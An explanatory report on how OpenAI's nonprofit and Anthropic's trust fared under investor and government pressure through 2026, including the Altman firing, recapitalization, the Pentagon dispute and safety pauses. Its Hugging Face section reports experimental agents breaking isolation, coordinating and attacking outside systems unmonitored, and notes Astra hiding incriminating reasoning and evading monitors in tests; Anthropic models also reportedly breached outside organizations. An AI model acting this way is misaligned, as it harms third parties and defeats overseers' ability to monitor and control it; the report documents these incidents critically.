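On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision, and they needed no one else's permission: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Microsoft had by then committed about $13 billion, but it had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

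OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake. Part of their pay came as units that entitled them to a share of profits, and the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to buy some of these at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Employees probably had other reasons to object too, since many admired Altman and the board gave them very little explanation.

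Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a license to its technology. Within three days of Altman's firing, it offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned.

The directors could have stayed, but they would have controlled an organization with almost no employees. Altman returned within five days. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined D'Angelo on it. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up the following year.

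In return, the old directors kept Altman off the board until March 2024 and got him to accept an outside investigation. The law firm WilmerHale investigated and concluded that the board had dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, and that his conduct had not required dismissal. The episode therefore did not test whether directors could stop a dangerous model. Employees might have been more sympathetic to a board that had shown them evidence of a serious danger.

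Altman's dismissal was still a test of the nonprofit's control, and the nonprofit lost. It kept its legal powers, but it could not enforce the most important one, the power to dismiss the chief executive, against employees who could take their skills elsewhere. Its control was already weak before then. Toner later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, so it was in no position to delay the launch.

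This pressure could be greater today because OpenAI's employees now own ordinary shares, and investors valued the company in spring 2026 at about ten times its valuation in the Thrive sale.

### October 2024: money that could become debt

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. Under the investors' terms, their investment could become debt if OpenAI did not convert to a for-profit structure within two years. OpenAI reportedly expected to lose about $5 billion that year, so it would have struggled to repay them. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, which could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

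The charity controlled the company and could have refused both deals. By letting them go ahead, it accepted a large penalty if the structure stayed the same. OpenAI's leaders could later cite the investors' deadline as a reason to restructure, but they had agreed to that deadline. Their defense is that refusing the deals would have meant falling behind rivals that no charity controlled.

### The plan to end nonprofit control, and its reversal

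Two months after the first of these deals, OpenAI published its plan to end the charity's control of the business. The charity would have become, in OpenAI's words, "one of the best resourced non-profits in history".

The labs' case for independent overseers assumes that the overseers will defend their own authority. OpenAI's board instead proposed to give its authority away, and the resistance came from outside campaigners and, above all, the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Elon Musk and other investors added to the pressure in February 2025 by offering $97.4 billion for the charity's controlling interest. The offer was partly motivated by Musk's feud with Altman, and the board rejected it. But it put a public price on the control the charity was about to surrender, and made it harder to compensate the charity cheaply.

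In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control. It said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office investigated both the original and revised plans over a year and a half, with "extensive negotiations". OpenAI could not go ahead if either attorney general objected, so their views probably mattered more than any open letter, although the letters gave them arguments and public support.

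Investors stayed after the recapitalization, which removed the profit cap but kept the charity in control. SoftBank then paid its full share by the end of 2025. This suggests investors cared more about getting ordinary shares than about who appointed the directors.

In a letter to employees, Altman defended ending the cap. He argued that it had made sense when one organization seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. If he is right about competition, OpenAI may never earn enough for the cap to matter, in which case keeping it would have cost investors little. If OpenAI did come to dominate, the original reason for the cap would apply again, but nothing would cap investors' returns.

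### What the charity received in exchange

In the October 2025 recapitalization, the Foundation gave up its claim to profits above the cap in exchange for a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion, and a warrant. The Foundation's $25 billion grant pledge comes out of that stake, so the pledge is a plan for spending the proceeds, not an additional payment.

Whether the exchange was a good one depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. As a simplified example, suppose investors had put in $1 billion in total, with returns capped at 100 times their investment, and the charity owned everything above the cap. The table compares that arrangement with a 26% stake and no cap, leaving out the warrant.

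| Total value to divide | Charity's share with the cap | Charity's share with 26% and no cap |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $13 billion |
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $300 billion | $200 billion | $78 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

In this example, the charity does better with the 26% stake if the total is below about $135 billion and worse if it is above. The real break-even point was much higher, because investors had put in tens of billions of dollars by 2025, at multiples that OpenAI has not fully disclosed. The Foundation still gained in futures where OpenAI does moderately well and lost in those where it does spectacularly well, which include the futures the Foundation's mission is about.

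The warrant would offset a little of that loss, but only if the share price rose tenfold. The 26% stake implied that the whole company was worth $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would value OpenAI at about $5 trillion, or more if it issued new shares.

The Foundation can at least spend its money sooner than it could have spent profits above a cap. Not for Private Gain counted this as a benefit and valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. But the Foundation has been slow to spend. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, which is under 1% of its wealth. US law would require a private foundation to distribute about 5%.

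The charity also lost its unilateral power to withhold AGI from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest commercial partner. Under OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, the charity's board decided when OpenAI had achieved AGI, and Microsoft's license did not cover such a system. Under the October 2025 agreement, an independent panel of experts, which may be more objective than OpenAI's own directors, must verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights now run until 2032 and cover models developed after AGI.

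### The word "safely"

OpenAI's charity states its mission in its yearly tax return. The mission used to be to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the return for 2024, filed in November 2025, it became to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". *OpenAI Report Card* treats the removal of "safely" as part of a longer retreat from safety.

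The new wording matches the mission in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, and a tax form does not set the directors' legal duty, so the change is less serious than it looks. The other deletion, which removed the claim to be unconstrained by the need for a financial return, is more revealing. The charity can no longer easily make that claim when its wealth consists of shares in a company preparing to go public.

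### The Hugging Face attack

By 2026 the nonprofit's main means of control was its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent body under Zico Kolter. After the recapitalization, Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed the authority the committee already had. In May 2026 he described in court the committee's two formal requests to delay a model, which are the best evidence that it has used that authority.

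That summer's events tested nonprofit control much harder. OpenAI was training its next flagship model and had just sent regulators a draft prospectus. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was an experimental one that OpenAI did not intend to release. Roughly 1,200 agents, meant to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these evaluations. According to the California Attorney General, the company learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

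The committee had a contractual right to approve OpenAI's actions on safety and security, so it could probably have insisted on a halt in June, when staff first linked suspicious activity to the evaluation. There is no public evidence that anyone consulted it then. Its only documented role was in the later review of the incident, which an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in July was taking place "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee".

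CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta as blaming the attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development". Other labs' models have also broken into outside systems, but the committee exists to counter this kind of commercial pressure, and it either did not know about the warning signs or did not stop the tests.

Changes inside OpenAI may have made such warnings less likely to reach it. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law and European rules. Not for Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the older Preparedness Framework, partly because it mostly covers models released to outsiders, whereas the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes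 this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Training pauses and the release of Astra

OpenAI then slowed some of its work. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model, Astra, and was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month, the technology journalist Alex Heath described a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources to safety in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

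OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company stopped certain frontier training for two weeks and held back larger training runs for longer, until it had tightened its security. It restarted the largest run on 28 August. On 1 September it designated Astra its first model at the Critical level, meaning that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It released the model two days later but limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

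The case for the release was reasonable. In a test modeled on the Hugging Face attack, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to specify safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level. Not for Private Gain found that OpenAI had not done so when it made the designation.

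OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors in tests, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI was releasing this more capable model just after an attack that its monitoring had missed. A committee bound to consider only the mission might reasonably have approved the release, given Astra's better behavior overall. Neither document mentions the committee or the Foundation.

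Six days after the release, Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee, which the Foundation said governs safety and security "across all of OpenAI". In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano warned that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

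### A second pause and a canceled launch

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, it later said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI made the claim in *People must remain in control of the future*, a November essay published under the names of Altman, Brockman and the company. They used the example to argue for standards that would bind every lab, so that cautious ones did not fall behind.

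On 28 September, the day before its annual developers' conference, OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model fell short on safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it had failed tests of safety and alignment, including some on honesty.

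OpenAI's decision to scrap the release of a new AI model is the clearest case in its history of giving up a finished product for safety reasons. The sacrifice was limited, since OpenAI had added two other models to the GPT-6 family the week before and said more would follow soon. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, which relayed a CNBC report.

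### Who made the decisions

The table sets out what OpenAI and the press have disclosed about the committee's part in each decision.

| Decision in 2026 | Disclosed role of the Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|
| Continuing the cyber tests in June and July | None |
| Reviewing the Hugging Face attack | Oversight of the review, according to OpenAI |
| Pausing frontier training, then restarting it in August | None |
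| Releasing GPT-6 Astra | None |
| Pausing training and evaluation again in September | None |
| Canceling GPT-6.1 Astra | None |

The public record therefore does not show whether the Foundation or its committee ordered or approved any of the pauses or the cancellation. The committee may have approved all these decisions, as its contract seems to require, and OpenAI may not have thought this worth announcing. Or managers may have made the decisions alone and told the committee later.

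The difference matters because managers also had commercial reasons to be careful. After the attack, OpenAI faced public investigations, nervous customers and calls for new laws. Carmakers with no public mission also recall cars with faulty brakes. The pauses would be better evidence for nonprofit control if Kolter's committee had demanded them against managers' wishes.

Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave some idea of how OpenAI's leaders see the division of labor when he testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that the public benefit corporation "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to deny the charity's oversight role. But his first description left out the charity's committee, which the attorneys general had made responsible for checking the company's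 work on safety.

A dispute in October raised doubts about what the committee would hear from employees. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The researchers said the company had punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). They addressed an open letter to the board and the committee, among others. OpenAI replied that they had mishandled sensitive information and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, as quoted in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

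Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the reply came from OpenAI's research leaders, who did not mention the committee. An independent inquiry by Kolter and Christiano would have been more convincing, especially to employees deciding whether it was safe to bring them bad news.

### Sold in stages, or saved by public pressure

Critics can read this history as a gradual sale. The charity sold a limited share of profits in 2019 and the rest of the upside in 2025. In between, it found it could not dismiss a chief executive whom employees wanted to keep, and it accepted money on terms that penalized it for keeping its existing structure. It also gave up its direct management of the business and its sole authority to declare AGI. Each step had a plausible justification, usually that OpenAI would otherwise fall behind, and OpenAI could use the same justification for further concessions.

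The other reading is that public pressure preserved the core of nonprofit control. The Foundation can still appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors, who must put the mission first on safety issues. It would have lost that control under the December 2024 plan. Not for Private Gain takes a position between the two readings, calling the restructuring "a major loss for the public" but saying the charity kept its critical role in safety.

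The second reading better describes where OpenAI ended up legally, while the first better describes how its directors behaved. In 2024 the directors proposed ending the charity's control, and two elected officials, with help from campaigners, then defended it. This is poor evidence for the labs' claim that independent overseers will resist commercial pressure.

A defender of the nonprofit structure can fairly answer that the officials had this leverage only because OpenAI was a charity. The directors of an ordinary company could have reorganized it without asking the officials. On this view the legal form worked, though more through public supervision than through the nonprofit's board.

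The attorneys general preserved the Foundation's power to choose directors, but they cannot make it use that power. The hardest test of nonprofit control would be a safety dispute in which thousands of employees who own shares sided with management, as employees did in 2023.

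## Whether Anthropic's commitments held under commercial and government pressure

Anthropic's trustees have had no known conflict with its management, so the trust's history includes nothing like the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman. The best evidence comes from how Anthropic handled promises that became hard to keep, two of which were tested in the same week. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge to stop developing models that it could not make safe. Two days later Dario Amodei refused to drop two limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude, although the government had threatened to blacklist the company.

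### The pledge to pause

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments, such as putting stricter safeguards in place if a model became able to help people make biological weapons. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* quotes Anthropic as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety work fell behind. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the October 2024 version as keeping a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

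The February 2026 version dropped that commitment. Anthropic now lists the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever other companies do. It separately recommends more demanding safeguards for the whole industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Participants in a forum discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, disagreed over whether such if-then commitments had ever meant that a company would stop even if others did not. Anthropic's own account mostly settles this, since it describes the old policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

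Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not call the risk low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
- Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organization RAND describes its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.
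- The US government had shown little interest in regulating AI for safety.
- If one careful company paused, less careful rivals would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

Only the argument about rivals supports dropping the commitment to pause. A company that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous has more reason to promise to stop when in doubt, and if nobody can build a safeguard yet, that is a reason to wait. But waiting could have meant stopping indefinitely while competitors carried on, which is presumably why Anthropic changed the policy before it reached the higher thresholds. Anthropic concedes that the situation it feared, with a careful company stopping while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen".

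Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a member of Anthropic's board who did not want the company "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The image is awkward for the company because Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast knowing he would want to break free when he heard the Sirens, and Anthropic created its trust for a similar reason.

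Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the change, defends it as correcting a mistake. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he thinks Anthropic should never have made such specific commitments and should set ambitious goals instead. Anthropic now publishes a safety roadmap and grades its own progress, but says the roadmap's goals are not "hard commitments". A company that misses such goals may be embarrassed, but it can still release a model.

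### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay, but only for "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI was improving at about twice its earlier rate, so the company may be close to this threshold. Anthropic itself decides when it has crossed the threshold.

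The table shows when the promise would apply. The last row follows from the other two.

| Anthropic has a highly capable model, and... | Has it promised to delay? |
|---|---|
| it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | Yes, until its own safeguards are at least as good |
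| a close rival has weak safeguards | No |

One careless competitor is therefore enough to release Anthropic from its promise, even though both labs have always said the public most needs a careful company when others are careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April 2026 it amended the policy to make clear that it might. But this leaves the decision to whoever is in charge at the time, whereas the earlier pledge was valuable because it settled the decision in advance.

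### What the trustees could do about it

Under the current policy, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to it, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. The trustees can object to a change but cannot veto it. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor its changelog records what the trustees advised in February or how the directors voted.

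The new policy did give the trustees some power. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the board and the trust must both approve a decision that rests partly on what Anthropic calls a marginal risk argument, which holds that releasing a risky model adds little danger when rivals already have similar ones. In other cases the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and tell the board and the trust afterwards. Since late April the trustees have also been able to demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and reject the reviewers the company proposes, and Anthropic has to brief them regularly.

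This approval requirement is the closest Anthropic's trustees come to the power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to halt a release. It is less secure, because Anthropic's board could remove it after only consulting the trustees, whereas an agreement with California backs the OpenAI committee's power. The requirement is also open to dispute, because it applies only if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, and the policy does not specify who judges that.

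### The Pentagon's demand

The two limits at issue in the Pentagon dispute predated it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave the military looser terms than its ordinary customers. Those terms permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

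In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. The company also said that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

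Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If he refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from every federal agency and the military's partners, or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei answered publicly on the 26th that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

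The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic later estimated that the blacklisting could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the government's actions. Amodei had heard the threat of blacklisting before he refused, so this was a far more expensive decision than Anthropic's choice not to build image generators.

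On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon made its formal designations in March under two different laws (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026), so Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

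| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
| Next step | The government said it would appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

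Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, though she said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The law behind the designation concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and the government had shown no reason to think that Anthropic would. The government's own conduct suggested that Anthropic was not such an adversary. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here." By April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

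ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority of the appeals court in Washington had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build its restrictions into future versions of Claude. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

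The second ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has overturned three major rulings in the government's favor since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

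### A refusal that cuts both ways

Anthropic's defenders can fairly cite this dispute as evidence that the company will lose money for a principle. It gave up a contract and risked billions of dollars in revenue to keep limits that it could not enforce. It also held out against the government, which a federal judge later found had broken the law.

The same facts support the legitimacy objection. A private company decided that some lawful military uses of its technology were unacceptable, and voters had no say in that decision. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer 2026) he objected to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of something the armed forces depend on.

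Anthropic has a good answer to much of this, since Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It is harder to defend what Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025, where, Michael testified, they told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to either limit. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and the company may have meant the offer as a concession. But a government can weigh a fixed limit before it signs a contract, while granting exceptions by phone would have required executives to decide, in the middle of an operation, whether the military could go ahead.

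The surveillance limit also covered only Americans, although Anthropic's purpose refers to humanity. There may be good practical reasons for this, because American agencies have long spied abroad and were unlikely to accept a ban. Still, the foreigners it left out had no say in the decision.

The government's pressure did not meet the objection's standard of accountability either. Trump, unlike the company, was elected, but Lin found that he and Hegseth punished the company for its speech without first giving it a chance to respond. Public control of a lab is better than private control only if it follows the law. The appeals court's ruling, however, means that a public-benefit mission gives a lab little protection, because the judges considered only the restrictions and not the reasons for them.

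Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, represented the company at the February meeting. The trustees do not appear in the court's account of the negotiations.

### Slowing down alone and slowing down together

Anthropic also slowed some of its own work that summer, after its models had broken into outside organizations during tests. It announced in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated tasks on which a model practices) for several weeks. The pause was a real precaution, but it was brief and covered only part of Anthropic's training.

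In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that labs admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, and according to thezvi it kept to that position in its prospectus.

This is consistent with the February policy, and a coordinated slowdown may well be the only kind that works. It is also the kind that would hurt Anthropic least, because the company would lose no ground to rivals who slowed down too. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to have its AI improve itself, and the company warns that it will lose to competitors if it fails. Anthropic is therefore asking the industry to pace the development that it has told investors its business depends on.

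The prospectus warns that Anthropic's mission may cost it business. This warning protects the company from investors who might later claim that it misled them, and makes a costly decision easier to defend, but does not commit Anthropic to making one. Thezvi thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to pay for safety, which would be unsurprising in a document meant to sell shares.

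### Hundreds of billions in computing bills

Anthropic's contracts for computing power give some idea of how much pressure its overseers will face. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, put these commitments at about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years. They include $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, which Anthropic must pay "regardless of actual usage". Thezvi estimates the total at roughly $800 billion.

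Spread evenly, the lower figure is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year if it held steady. At that rate, computing contracts would take most of the company's revenue. The entire Pentagon contract would have paid for less than two days of computing under those contracts.

Anthropic can probably afford a short pause. In mid-2026, before its stock-market listing, it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover two or three years of these payments. It could also use idle training computers to serve customers or do safety research. But in a pause of a year or more, Anthropic would still owe the money while customers moved to better models, and the founders', employees' and investors' shares would fall in value. The trustees own no shares, but they would need help from directors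 whom the founders accept.

### Structure, conviction or advantage

Each of these decisions has at least three possible explanations. Anthropic's legal structure may have led to it, the founders may have believed in it, or it may have been good for business.

| Decision | Structure | Founders' convictions | Commercial advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the pause pledge | Trustees had at most an advisory role | Stopping alone would not make the world safer | No pledge to hold up a profitable model |
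| Refusing the Pentagon | No visible part for the trust | The limits were years old, and Amodei had defended them in writing | A better reputation, but a large expected loss |
| Pausing some training in August | Trustees were entitled to regular briefings | Caution about models that had escaped their tests | Less risk of lawsuits and lost customers |
| Calling for a slower industry | The trust has no power over other labs | Fear that AI is advancing faster than safety work | Rivals would have to slow down too |

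The Pentagon refusal is the best evidence that Anthropic believed in its commitments. Amodei could not have known in February that a judge would side with him or that Anthropic's revenue would keep growing, and a company that only wanted good publicity could have found a less risky way to get it.

Anthropic's refusal is weak evidence for its governance structure. OpenAI, which a charity controls, announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with the government. OpenAI said its deal included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a staff memo that The Information published. Control by people with a public mission evidently allowed either choice. Public benefit corporation status may have made Anthropic's directors less afraid of a shareholder lawsuit, but an ordinary board could probably have defended the same refusal as protecting the company's reputation.

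The February policy is harder to interpret because it fit both the leaders' stated beliefs and Anthropic's commercial interests. The commercial explanation would be more plausible if minutes showed that executives had a particular model in mind when they dropped the pledge. If Anthropic later paused for months while a careless rival kept going, its leaders' stated beliefs would look more sincere. For outsiders, the August pause is little evidence either way, since OpenAI paused training in the same month after a similar embarrassment.

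Outsiders would need a case in which the trust changed the outcome before they could credit it. Anthropic could publish the dates on which it consulted the trustees and any advice it rejected. Publishing directors' votes would also help, particularly if directors elected by the trust had opposed the founders. Another test will come when the founders leave, because limits that depended on their convictions may then lapse.

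The marginal risk rule may provide an earlier test. If Anthropic wants to release a dangerous model mainly because its rivals have similar ones, the trustees will have to approve or reject the risk report. Anthropic must publish at least a redacted version of that report, but it has not promised to publish the trustees' reasons.

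## How similar structures fared at other companies

OpenAI's charity has been in conflict with investors for only a few years, and Anthropic's trust has had no known conflict. Other companies have also promised to put a mission beside or above profit, some of them decades ago.

### xAI drops its benefit status

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of a Delaware PBC. Its stated aim was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada's formal requirements for xAI were stricter than Delaware's are for OpenAI Group or Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, an outsider had to assess xAI's compliance every year, and the company had to publish a report on its public impact.

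xAI gave up the status on 9 May 2024 without announcing it. At the time Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. The public learned of the change more than a year later, when CNBC reported on records filed with Nevada's secretary of state, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* relates. A group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had found the records. Even Musk's lawyer seems not to have known, since he described xAI as a public benefit corporation in a court filing in May 2025. OpenAI's lawyers made the same mistake that year in their letter to California's attorney general.

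According to Dailymotion, advocates accused xAI of using its public-benefit status for publicity, and the company never published an impact report. Nevada's stricter rules made no visible difference, though xAI held the status for less than a year and a half, so it may have owed only one report.

No one except xAI's owners had the power to object to the change, or even the right to be told about it. OpenAI could not change its mission as quietly, because the Foundation would have to approve the change and California's attorney general would be told in advance. Anthropic, as a listed company, would have to disclose any change to its certificate. The xAI case is therefore a warning about relying on benefit status without an outside body to guard it.

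### Google turns down DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a British AI lab, in 2014 for more than $500 million. DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofits use, according to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* Their reason was that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching, according to The Verge Today, citing the Wall Street Journal.

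In April 2021, Google ended talks about giving DeepMind more independence. It was still paying for DeepMind's large losses, so it had little financial reason to give up control. Instead, DeepMind got an ethics board, made up mostly of Google executives, to review its work.

DeepMind has since moved closer to its parent. In August 2026 its co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped back from chief executive to chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over day-to-day control, reports directly to Google's chief executive and has no separate title as head of DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*). By then the lab's next big model had missed three release dates, so Google may have wanted tighter control for ordinary business reasons.

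DeepMind's founders asked for a protected structure only after they had sold the company, when they could no longer insist on one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders set their terms while investors still needed to win them over. This timing matters a good deal, although OpenAI's history shows that a lab can also negotiate away its terms later, over successive funding rounds.

Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, both saw OpenAI's structure fail from inside the company. Gioino notes that they each later founded an AI company without mission guardians. They may have concluded that guardians don't work, or only that investors dislike them.

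### Ben & Jerry's: a board meant to last forever

Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker, is the closest precedent outside AI. Fried and Reiter named a theory after it, in which guardians harm both investors and the mission. The company was publicly listed, with left-wing politics and weak results. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it.

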